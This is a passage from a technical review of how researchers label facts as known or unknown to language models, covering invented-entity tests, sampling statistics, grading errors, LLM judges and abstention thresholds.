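The fine-tuned model refused almost all questions about invented organisms but failed to refuse more than a quarter of the unknown questions from real searches. Testing it only on invented organisms would therefore overstate how well it recognises what it doesn't know. Part of the gap arises because a real question counts as unknown unless the model answers it correctly ten times out of ten, so the unknowns include questions that the model usually gets right. On TriviaQA, the fine-tuned model correctly answered at least three in ten of the unknown questions it attempted.

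Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, provide the best evidence that behaviour on invented names carries over to real ones. They recombined parts of real terms and names into 62,411 new ones that don't appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with those for rare real concepts, but only at 0.306 with those for common ones.

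The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. This is compatible with the results from Llama-2. For example, if three models refused 90%, 80% and 70% of questions about invented things, and 50%, 40% and 30% of questions about rare real things, the correlation would be perfect despite a gap of 40 points. Invented names can therefore help to rank models by how readily they abstain, but they don't show how often a model will abstain on real questions. The comparison also doesn't account for which rare concepts each model knew, so some refusals to answer questions about them may have been mistakes.

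The wording of a question also affects how often models abstain. Jung and Gonen found that six widely used models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether an invented concept existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. "What is the capital of Corledo District?" also assumes that the district exists, so it is probably the harder kind of test.

It is difficult to prove that an invented name is new. Of the *PhantomBench* concepts checked by web search, 4.6% were flagged as existing, though removing them didn't change the findings. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) looked up samples of invented and real names in the Pile, a large public training corpus. Depending on the type of fact, the median invented name occurred 0 to 2 times and the median real name 112 to 1,989 times. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) screened its invented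 places with a geographical database and web searches, but doesn't guarantee that they are absent from training data that outsiders can't fully inspect. This is a minor weakness, because a few accidental matches are unlikely to teach a model an answer.

A more serious problem is that a model may refuse simply because the name is unfamiliar. Toledo District is a real place that appears in many documents, and a model can recognise the name without knowing the capital. The invented names may also contain other clues. Human raters found the invented entities in *PhantomBench* about as plausible as rare real ones, but less specific.

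### Events after the training data ends

Recent news provides questions about real people and places that a model can't have read the answers to. The "unknown" label is safe only if the event happened after the model's training data ends and nobody could have predicted the outcome. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) extracted 8,415 candidate questions from news reports and kept only 1,713 after checking them by hand. The rejects included questions about scheduled events and older facts, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. Some of the questions they kept were still guessable, such as which of two players won a tennis semi-final, where a blind guess would be right half the time.

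The date when a model's training data ends is also hard to determine. Pęzik and his co-authors looked for sudden drops in a model's scores as the events became more recent. For gpt-oss-120B, the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI gives a cutoff of July 2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average score, out of a maximum of 2, was 1.25 before the first drop, 0.93 between them and 0.05 after the second. Either model might therefore know about an event from early 2024, so a question about it can't safely be labelled unknown in advance. For models with downloadable weights, questions about events after the release date are safe, but newer models may know the answers.

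A model's refusal to answer questions about recent events may be a poor guide to how it handles other gaps in its knowledge. After the last drop, refusal rates ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pęzik and colleagues point out that developers may train a model to decline questions about anything after a stated date, even if its training data includes later events. Such a rule would work well for a question about last week's election, but not for one about the capital of Toledo District.

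### Models trained on a known set of facts

Researchers who train a model from scratch can decide which facts its training data contains. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained on synthetic text based on 52,183 Wikipedia articles. One of them, Baguettotron-MoE, abstained 67% of the time when asked about entities outside that set. The paper argues that training a model on articles about elephants doesn't teach it about giraffes. This is reasonable, but an article about elephants can mention giraffes, so excluding an article doesn't exclude every fact about its subject. The "known" labels are less reliable because, as with nanochat, a fact can appear in training without the model learning it.

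Another approach is to teach new facts to an existing model. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) used synthetic biographies to separate new facts from those the models had already learned. Most of the experiments used small models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, with some checks on models of up to 32 billion parameters. One stated limitation is that the artificial data may lack the noise and complexity of ordinary text, though the paper partly addresses this by repeating the analysis on real questions.

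Even if the text is realistic, results from small models may not apply to large ones, because more of a large model's errors are failures to recall stored facts. Experimenters can't test for these failures with facts they kept out of the training data, because the model never stored those facts.

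## Sampling answers without retrieval and grading them

People can't grade millions of answers, and questions whose status is fixed in advance reveal little about the gaps of a particular model. Most labels therefore come from putting each question to the model several times, without documents, and letting a program grade the answers. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose questions and check their reference answers.
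2. Fix the prompt, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer.
3. Draw n answers to each question, starting afresh each time.
4. Discard invalid answers, such as those cut off before the model gets to the point.
5. Grade the rest against the reference answer.
6. Divide the number of accepted answers by the number of valid ones.

The success rate of 0.67 for Toledo District could be inaccurate because of chance in the sampling, an unusual prompt, a bad reference answer or a bad grader.

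### Luck in the draw

Each answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the average score is the true success rate, p. A score of 1 occurs with probability p and lies 1 − p above the average, while a score of 0 occurs with probability 1 − p and lies p below it. The variance of one score is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the total of n scores has a variance of np(1 − p). The estimated success rate is this total divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n² = p(1 − p)/n and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

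Researchers have chosen very different values of n. In a study of uncertainty measures, Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, graded a single greedy answer per question, which can only produce a 0 or a 1. Others have drawn more, and the Toledo District example has 30 answers:

| Study or example | Sampled answers per question | Standard error at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Aijaz and colleagues | 8 | 0.18 |
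| Cheng and colleagues | 10 | 0.16 |
| Toledo District example | 30 | 0.09 |

With 20 correct answers out of 30, the standard error for Toledo District is 0.086, so the true rate probably lies between 0.50 and 0.84. Halving that range would take 120 answers. The error is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards 0 and 1, but the formula fails when every answer is wrong, because it gives an error of zero. A model with a success rate of 31% still has a 5% chance of getting none of eight answers right. With 30 answers, a model with a success rate of just under 10% has the same chance of getting none right.

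Eight answers are rather few for judging a single question, such as the one about Toledo District, but they are plenty for measuring how often a model is right overall. With eight answers to each of 1,000 questions, random sampling adds a standard error of at most 0.006 to the mean success rate.

### More answers from the same prompt

Sampling more answers doesn't remove error caused by the prompt. Gekhman and colleagues put four solved questions of the same type before each question, using ten different sets of four. With each set they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. Some of the greedy answers about Toledo District were Belmopan and others were Punta Gorda. Greedy decoding isn't random, so the choice of solved examples must have caused the difference.

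Suppose the success rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of s. If a tester splits N answers evenly among m randomly chosen prompts, the estimate has a variance of about s²/m + w/N, where w is the average of p(1 − p) across prompts. Increasing N shrinks only the second term. The three wordings of the Toledo question discussed earlier had success rates of 0.67, 0.90 and 0.40, which gives s = 0.25 and w = 0.18. The standard errors are then:

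| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 30 answers | 0.26 |
| 1 prompt, 1,000 answers | 0.25 |
| 10 prompts, 3 answers each | 0.11 |

Gekhman and colleagues found that their "unknown" labels were less reliable when they used fewer than ten prompts. After further training on other facts, the model correctly answered more of the questions labelled unknown. Using fewer prompts also meant sampling fewer answers in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. Their method also takes a lot of computation, since labelling the whole dataset requires more than 15 million answers.

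A company whose product uses one fixed prompt should sample all its answers with that prompt rather than average over several, because it needs the success rate under that prompt.

### Errors in the reference answers

If a reference answer is wrong, correct replies are marked wrong, however many the tester samples. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports that for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, two people had to agree on each reference answer. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions as a check, and an automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Fifteen of the 56 were the grader's mistakes, and about 28 came from real faults in the data, so the paper estimates the dataset's error rate at around 3%. This check would miss an error if the third person relied on the same mistaken web page as the first two.

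*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found more problems when cleaning up the set. It removed 145 (12%) of the 1,218 questions that had survived earlier filters, because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks, because those filters favoured questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. When a reference answer is wrong, models that know the fact are marked wrong, so favouring questions that models fail also raises the share of wrong reference answers.

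The same thing happens when a tester collects questions a model can't answer. Suppose 3% of the references are wrong, and a model knows 900 out of 1,000 answers. It will be marked wrong on the 100 it doesn't know and on 27 that it does, so 21% of its "unknown" labels will be wrong. For a model that knows only 100 of the answers, the share is 0.3%, so reference errors that hardly affect a weak model's labels can make many of a strong model's "unknown" labels wrong.

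Checking every question reduces errors in the reference answers but doesn't eliminate them. A second annotator validated every question in *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose answers include lists, but a later audit found errors in 8 of 481 reference answers (1.7%), mostly because the question was ambiguous.

Grading numeric answers requires a tolerance as well as a reference value. Haas and colleagues accept any longitude for Lilongwe between 33.7586 and 33.8022, where the original reference was a single value. Adding such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4.

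### Matching words

The simplest grader is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. If the reference is "Punta Gorda", it rejects "It is Punta Gorda". Substring match, also called containment or lexical matching, accepts any answer that contains the reference. It accepts correct answers written as full sentences, but also wrong answers that mention the reference, such as "Belmopan, though some people say Punta Gorda".

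Word-overlap graders give partial credit. One common version, token F1, combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Punta Gorda", the answer "The capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda" has two matching words out of eight, so the shares are 0.25 and 1 and the score is 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.40. The wrong answer "Punta Arenas", a city in Chile, scores 0.50, so no cut-off can accept the correct answer and reject the wrong one.

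Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared graders on answers from five systems, including GPT-4 and Bing. Two annotators looked up the facts without seeing the reference answers, and a third settled disagreements. The 384 answers they could classify give the following averages, where full credit is 100%:

| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from correct answers |
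|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Word overlap (token F1) | 6.9% | 66.6% |
| Substring match | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| Language model, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% |

Exact match does so badly here because chat systems answer in sentences. In the same group's pilot study, it missed 42% of correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues had better results with it because their solved examples taught the model to reply with a bare name. They read 100 answers that exact match had rejected and judged 90 of them to be wrong. The share of correct answers that exact match misses also depends on how many answers it accepts. If it accepts 400 out of 1,000 answers and 10% of the 600 it rejects are also correct, it has missed 60 out of 460 correct answers, or 13%.

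Early work on knowledge boundaries relied on substring match because it agreed fairly well with human judgments. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation that found agreement of about 90% on a subset of TriviaQA and over 80% on Natural Questions. Agreement counts wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers together, so it can be high even when a grader rejects a large share of the correct answers, if the model gives few correct answers.

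### Eight answers to each of 791,060 facts

Aijaz and colleagues carried out the largest application of the procedure so far. GLM-5.2, a language model that they excluded from the tests, wrote one question in Arabic and one in English for each of the 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. Each fact came with a supporting sentence from the article. They instructed the five tested models only to answer concisely and gave them no solved examples. Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 0.7, producing about 12.7 million answers.

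An answer was valid if the model finished normally or wrote anything after its reasoning. Aijaz and colleagues left out any question for which fewer than half of the answers were valid. This excluded fewer than 0.1% of questions when the models answered without reasoning, but 7–8% when Gemma-4-12B reasoned first. When they gave Gemma more space on 6,000 of the excluded questions, it ran out again on half, while 45.2% turned out to be unknown and only 1.3% known. Discarding unfinished answers therefore makes a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Qwen3.6-35B ran out of space while reasoning in about a fifth of its samples, and the grader treated the reasoning as the answer, so a correct name that the model had only considered could count as a success.

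The grader was a substring match with allowances for Arabic spelling, digits and dates. The reference answers were in Arabic, so most correct answers in English would have failed. Aijaz and colleagues added *aliases* (alternative names) from Wikipedia's redirects and its links between languages, and used machine translations where Wikipedia had none. In a pilot with 200 facts, this raised the number labelled known in English from 6 (3%) to 30 (15%).

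To check the grader, Aijaz and colleagues had other language models regrade 1,080 answers for each of four models. They weighted the results to represent the full set:

| Model graded | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.3% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2.8% | 10.7% | 13.4% |

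These are percentages of all answers, most of which were wrong and easy to reject. As a share of the correct answers, the errors are much larger. The grader accepted about 10% of Gemma-4-12B's answers. Subtracting the 1.3% it should have rejected and adding the 4.5% it should have accepted gives about 13.5% correct, so it missed roughly a third of the correct answers. The same calculation for gpt-oss-120B gives 31% missed. These estimates are rough, but they are close to the 28% that Feng and colleagues measured for substring matching, using human labels.

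Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that their shares of unknown facts are upper bounds. Their main finding, that most of these facts are unknown to every model, still holds by a wide margin after the correction. Comparisons between models are less reliable, because the grader's error differs by up to nine percentage points between models. The regrading also relied on language models. Two of them agreed on about 95% of the answers they both graded, but both could tend to mark wrong answers as correct.

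A language model compared 1,500 of the reference answers with their supporting sentences and found none contradicted, though in 12.1% of cases the sentence alone wasn't enough to tell whether the answer was correct. This check can't detect mistakes in Wikipedia.

### Scattered errors and repeated errors

An average error rate doesn't show how many labels are wrong, because that depends on how the errors are spread over the questions. Consider a model that always answers 100 particular questions correctly, and a grader that misses 5% of correct answers. If each miss is independent, the chance that ten correct answers in a row all pass is 0.95 to the power of 10, or 60%. If the grader instead rejects a certain spelling every time, and the model always uses that spelling on five of the questions, the grader still misses 5% of the answers, but the results look very different:

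| Result out of 100 questions | Independent misses | Repeated misses |
|---|---|---|
| All ten answers accepted | 60 | 95 |
| At least eight accepted | 99 | 95 |
| None accepted | 0 | 5 |

Cheng and colleagues counted a question as known only if all ten answers passed. If misses are independent, that rule would label 40 of these 100 known questions as unknown. Allowing two failures would almost eliminate these errors. However, the five questions with repeated misses would still be labelled unknown, even if 1,000 answers were drawn for each.

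Repeated grading errors seem to be common. Feng and colleagues ran a yes-or-no language-model grader twice on the same answers. Its scores differed by only 0.018 on average, but it withheld almost 20% of the credit that correct answers deserved, so most of its errors recurred on the second run. Averaging several gradings removes only the errors that vary between runs. In their development data, a grader of this kind wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the list of reference answers was incomplete. Such gaps cause repeated errors because a missing alias affects every answer that uses it.

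A tester can quickly check for repeated misses by reading the questions where the model gave the same answer nearly every time and the grader rejected every sample. Some of these answers will be wrong, but others will be right answers under another name, and adding that name as an alias corrects the grades of all the samples that used it.

### Language models as judges

A language model used as a grader can match "PG" to Punta Gorda or find the right answer in a long reply. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that a language-model judge was the most common grader, used in 39%. Sixty-one of the papers used automatic graders, and only 14 of those checked them against human grading.

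Judges usually grade answers more accurately than word-overlap measures do. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared a judge with the word-overlap measure ROUGE on 200 answers from a Mistral model, and the judge's decisions were much closer to those of human graders. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on an ordinary set.

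Judges have trouble grading some kinds of answer. Haas and colleagues had a judge grade the same replies ten times at a high temperature, then read those on which its grades varied most. In one case, the reference answer was that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour by 1913, and the model's reply was three a minute, or 180 an hour. In other replies, the model added unrequested details or said that the information didn't exist. Haas and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions to deal with such cases.

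A judge may also grade by what it has learned instead of by the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to grade by them. This almost never happened when the replacement matched what the judge had already learned, so the judges could evidently do the task. This tendency is useful if the reference is wrong. But a judge that has wrongly learned that Belmopan is the capital of Toledo District may accept "Belmopan" from a model that has learned the same mistake, and the question will then be labelled known. Aijaz and colleagues reduce this risk by never letting a judge grade models from its own family, but models from different companies can learn the same mistake from the same web pages.

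Feng and colleagues built FactForm, a grader meant to give the judge better evidence than its own memory. It accepts an answer that matches a reference unless the answer also contains a serious error. For other answers, it consults a short note made from Wikipedia passages. The search for those passages uses only the question, so the answer can't influence the evidence. FactForm withheld 8.2% of the credit from correct answers, less than half as much as the yes-or-no judge, but gave wrong answers 7.3% of the credit, compared with the judge's 2.7%. That trade-off is good where missed correct answers are the main problem, as they are in most of the studies above, though FactForm also adds a search for every question.

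### Grading errors and comparisons between methods

Grading errors can change which method for detecting wrong answers appears best. Ilia and Aziz tested seven measures of a model's confidence, such as the probability of its answer or its stated confidence, on four small models. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, first with human grades and then with automatic ones.

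For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence was the best measure by human grades, ranking the pair correctly 92% of the time. With the better automatic graders, its score fell by 11 points on average, and it was usually no longer the best measure. The scores of weak measures fell less, and some rose. For Qwen2.5-7B, entropy, which reflects how spread out the model's possible answers are, scored lowest by human grades, at 67%. With the worst graders, it scored 96% on average and was usually the best measure.

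Response length is a likely reason. Exact match, one of the worst graders, accepts mostly short answers, and the entropy of a whole answer tends to be lower when the answer is short. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that length biases both graders and confidence measures, which makes them agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. A boundary predictor trained on such grades could learn to recognise questions with short answers. Ilia and Aziz had only 100 human-graded answers per combination of model and dataset, so individual figures are uncertain, but the best measures did worse in most combinations.

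Feng and colleagues show how a one-sided grader produces this kind of reversal. They compared a model's raw confidence with adjusted versions fitted to exact-match grades, scoring each by the squared difference between the confidence and the grade (lower is better). One correct answer had a raw confidence of 1.00 and an adjusted confidence of 0.72. With a human grade of 1, the errors are 0 and 0.08, so the raw confidence scores better. Exact match graded the answer 0, which changes the errors to 1 and 0.52, so the adjusted confidence scores better. In the pilot, exact match's only mistakes were grading correct answers as wrong, and these all favoured lower confidence.

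On 141 pilot answers, the rules chosen by exact match looked better than raw confidence by 0.239, but were worse by 0.103 when people graded the answers. A system that used these rules and answered only when its confidence was at least 0.8 would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100, but only 8 more wrong ones. On new questions, the disadvantage shrank to 0.017, a difference that could be due to chance, so the size of the pilot result shouldn't be taken as typical.

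### Correcting for an imperfect grader

If people grade a sample of the same answers, a tester can estimate how often the automatic grader errs and correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from the statistics of medical tests. The grader's *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true accuracy is θ, the grader accepts a share

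a = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

of all answers. Solving for θ gives

θ = (a + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. If it accepts 54% of a model's answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.24/0.6, or 40%. This judge overstates accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when the true value is higher. A grader that rejects 30% of correct answers but accepts only 1% of wrong ones understates any accuracy above about 3%, and substring match usually errs in this direction.

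The correction adds uncertainty because q₀ and q₁ are themselves estimates. If people had graded 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to measure them, and the judge had graded 10,000, the 95% interval around 40% would run from about 30% to 50%. If people had instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, the interval would be narrower, from 33% to 47%, so a judge this inaccurate isn't worth using to estimate the overall percentage. Lee and colleagues work out when adding a judge improves on human grades alone, and the judge has to be considerably more accurate than this one.

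The formula can't correct the label of a single question, because its error rates are averages over many questions, and the judge may be always right or always wrong on any one of them. If the judge accepted all 30 answers about Toledo District, for example, the formula would give a success rate of (1 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or about 1.17, which is impossible.

Comparing two models is also difficult because a judge can grade one model's answers well and the other's badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the denominator q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. Fiedler found a case where measuring the judge's error rates on one model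 and applying them to both gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

The grader that Aijaz and colleagues used was wrong about 4.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 13.4% of gpt-oss-120B's, so each model's measured accuracy would need a separate correction. Fiedler recommends measuring a grader's error rates for every model before assuming that they are the same. An alternative that was more stable in his simulations starts with the accuracy in the human-graded sample and adjusts it by how much more often the grader accepts answers in the full set than in that sample. This also requires human grades for each model.

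## Hard labels: sorting questions into known and unknown

A tester turns the success rate of 0.67 for the Toledo District question into a hard label by comparing it with one or more thresholds. Researchers have chosen very different thresholds, and some rules drop questions like this one from the data.

### The main rules

Cheng and colleagues counted a question as known only if all ten sampled answers were correct. Aijaz and colleagues called a question known if at least 75% of its valid answers were correct, weak if at least 25% but less than 75% were, and unknown otherwise. With eight valid answers, a question is known if six or more are correct and weak if two to five are.

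Gekhman and colleagues used four categories, in a scheme they named SliCK. SliCK looks first at the ten greedy answers to a question, and turns to the 160 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 only if all ten are wrong:

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not used | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not used | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
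| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? |

Of the 81,700 training questions, 24% were HighlyKnown, 25% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 34% Unknown.

A fourth rule discards questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, tested a version called R-Tuning-01, which samples ten answers to each question and keeps the question only if all ten are right or all ten are wrong. They also tested plain R-Tuning, which labels each question by whether a single answer is correct.

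For a question with a true success rate of two thirds, these are the most likely results:

| Rule | Most likely result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All of ten correct | Unknown | 98% |
| Cuts at 75% and 25%, eight answers | Weak | 53% |
| Ten right or ten wrong, else discard | Discarded | 98% |
| One sampled answer | Known | 67% |

SliCK is strict about which questions it labels unknown, while the ten-out-of-ten rule is strict about which it labels known. A question with a success rate of 5% is almost certain to get at least one correct answer in 160 independent tries, so SliCK would put it in one of its three Known categories. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, a question with a success rate of 95% still has a 40% chance of being labelled unknown. Each rule suits its purpose, since Gekhman and colleagues wanted facts that the model really lacked, and Cheng and colleagues wanted a model that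 answered only when it was sure.

### What the threshold decides

A threshold implies a view about how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points and a refusal scores zero. Answering a question with success rate p then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive when

p > c / (1 + c).

If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, the threshold should be 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of three points and 0.9 to a penalty of nine, while no finite penalty justifies a threshold of 1.0. The Toledo District question is worth answering as long as the penalty is less than two points.

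Developers who train a model on hard labels build the choice of threshold into the model, and changing it later normally requires retraining. Cheng and colleagues avoided retraining by labelling the same training questions at all ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 and adding a set in which every reply was a refusal. Each question began with a sentence stating a confidence level, calculated as 1.1 minus the threshold. If seven of the ten answers about Toledo District were correct, the question would appear seven times with an answer and four times with a refusal. A user could then make the model more or less cautious by changing the confidence level in the prompt. On TriviaQA, the model scored slightly better at the strictest threshold than a model trained for that threshold alone.

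*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also puts the threshold in the prompt, but as a probability. The instruction is to answer only if the chance of being correct exceeds the stated number. The same two solved examples follow at every threshold. The reply to a question about the capital of France is "Paris", and the reply to a question about a number that an unspecified person privately chose is "IDK". Both replies are sensible at almost any threshold, so the examples show the format but not where a given threshold separates questions to answer from those that should get "IDK".

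### More refusals and a moving test

Cheng and colleagues tested how the threshold affects a model's behaviour by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, on labels made at different thresholds. Higher thresholds put more refusals in the training data, and the trained model refused more often and gave fewer correct answers. At a threshold of 1.0, 55% of the test questions were labelled unknown, but the model refused 65% of all test questions, including 43% of those labelled known.

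Some of this effect comes from the proportion of refusals in the training data. An and colleagues held the training set at 20,000 questions and varied only the share labelled known. As that share rose, newer models gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. A developer who raises the threshold therefore changes both the meaning of the labels and the balance between them.

Cheng and colleagues also reported that truthfulness kept improving as the threshold rose, and concluded that a high threshold helps a model distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. Their truthfulness score is the share of questions answered correctly plus the share rightly refused, and a refusal is right if the question is labelled unknown. Their conclusion therefore follows only if the test labels stay the same while the training threshold changes.

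The scores for different thresholds almost certainly come from different test sets. The paper doesn't say so outright, but it describes a separate dataset for each threshold, each with its own test set, and reports scores on "different Idk datasets" ("Idk" stands for "I don't know"). In the code released with the paper, OpenMOSS's *Say-I-Dont-Know*, the test file's name includes the threshold.

If the test labels changed with the threshold, scores at different thresholds aren't comparable. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, 45 of them correctly, and refuses the other 40. Of the refused questions, 20 have a measured success rate below 0.5, and another 15 have a rate of at least 0.5 but below 1. The model scores 45 + 20 = 65 with a test threshold of 0.5, and the same replies score 45 + 35 = 80 with a test threshold of 1.0. Raising the test threshold can never lower this score, because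 correct answers always count and the number of refusals counted as right can only grow or stay the same.

At the strictest threshold, a model can also score very well by refusing to answer. On Natural Questions, the set of Google searches, 75.35% of the test questions were labelled unknown at a threshold of 1.0. A model that refused everything would have scored 75.35, while the best trained model scored 72.30. The rising truthfulness curve is therefore poor evidence that strict labels improve a model's self-knowledge, though they may still do so.

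In preference training, a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The basic form of this method scored 74.3 at a threshold of 0.5 but only 66.1 at 1.0, because the model sometimes failed to reproduce the exact refusal sentence that the scoring program checked for. Adding a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning mostly fixed this and changed the scores to 72.4 and 77.9, so the higher threshold now gave the better score.

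One way to avoid moving labels is to report how often a model is right, wrong or silent, which requires no labels at all. The figures for two of the methods, both trained at a threshold of 1.0, are:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 6.0% | 65.4% |
| Best of ten replies, chosen by a trained scorer | 38.4% | 9.5% | 52.1% |

The second method gives 9.8 more correct answers per hundred questions, but also 3.5 more wrong ones. It is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about 2.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

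Another option is to test refusals on questions whose status is fixed in advance. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which studies fine-tuning on data matched to a model's knowledge, uses equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every question would be right half the time. These labels don't depend on a threshold, but refusing to define an invented word is a different skill from recognising gaps in knowledge about real places.

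### Questions near a cut

A question's label also depends on luck, especially when its success rate is close to a cut. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 and the model answers eight times. There are 256 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. Six or more answers are right in 28 + 8 + 1 = 37 of them, so the question is labelled known 14% of the time under the rule that Aijaz and colleagues used. At most one answer is right in nine of the sequences, so it is labelled unknown 4% of the time. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

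| True success rate | Labelled known | Labelled weak | Labelled unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | under 0.1% | 19% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 63% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 14% | 82% | 4% |
| 0.67 | 47% | 53% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 32% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% |

For Toledo District, the choice between known and weak is close to a coin toss.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, give a general bound on such errors. Their subject is the choice of solved examples for a prompt, but they too sort questions by estimated success rate. If the true rate lies a distance Δ from a cut, then the chance that T independent trials put the estimate on the wrong side is at most

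exp(−2TΔ²).

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent scores is likely to differ from its true value. The error falls exponentially with the number of trials and with the square of the distance, so halving the distance quadruples the number of trials needed for the same guarantee.

To keep the chance of a wrong label below 5%, 24 answers are enough if the true rate is 0.25 from the cut, 150 if it is 0.10 away and 600 if it is 0.05 away. These numbers are conservative. With eight answers and a distance of 0.25, for example, the bound allows an error of 37%, but the exact chance that a question with a true rate of 0.5 reaches a cut of 0.75 is 14%. For a question exactly on the cut, the bound is 1, and no number of answers will settle the label. Wang and colleagues call any hard sorting of such questions inherently ambiguous.

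For a whole dataset, the same reasoning gives a higher figure of 829 answers per fact to be 95% sure of labelling all 791,060 facts correctly, leaving aside those within 0.10 of a cut. Aijaz and colleagues drew eight per fact, so some wrong labels were inevitable, although most of their facts were far from either cut.

The number of samples can also shift the effective threshold. A question with a success rate of 0.93 gives ten correct answers out of ten about half the time, so the rule that Cheng and colleagues used roughly separates questions with success rates above 0.93 from those below it. Requiring 30 out of 30 would raise that point to about 0.98. Percentage thresholds have a similar problem. One correct answer out of four reaches 25% and earns the label "weak", but one out of eight doesn't. Aijaz and colleagues noticed this when they recalculated labels from fewer answers. This is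 another reason to state the number of samples along with the threshold.

These calculations don't account for the grader's mistakes, which can put a question on the wrong side of a cutoff no matter how many answers the tester samples.

### Labels on a second measurement

The retest by Aijaz and colleagues, described earlier, fits this pattern. With Gemma-4-12B, 98.9% of the unknown labels repeated, compared with 93.3% of the known labels and 59.6% of the weak ones. Only one of the 1,814 unknown labels changed to known. Most unknown facts had no correct answers in the first draw, so their true rates were probably close to zero, well below the 25% cut.

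Weak labels are less stable because the category has a cut on each side, so even a question in the middle of the range is only 0.25 from the nearest cut. With eight answers, no true success rate gives more than an 85% chance of the weak label, so the repeat rate could not reach 100%. The observed repeat rate of 59.6% suggests that many of these facts had true success rates close to a cut or beyond it.

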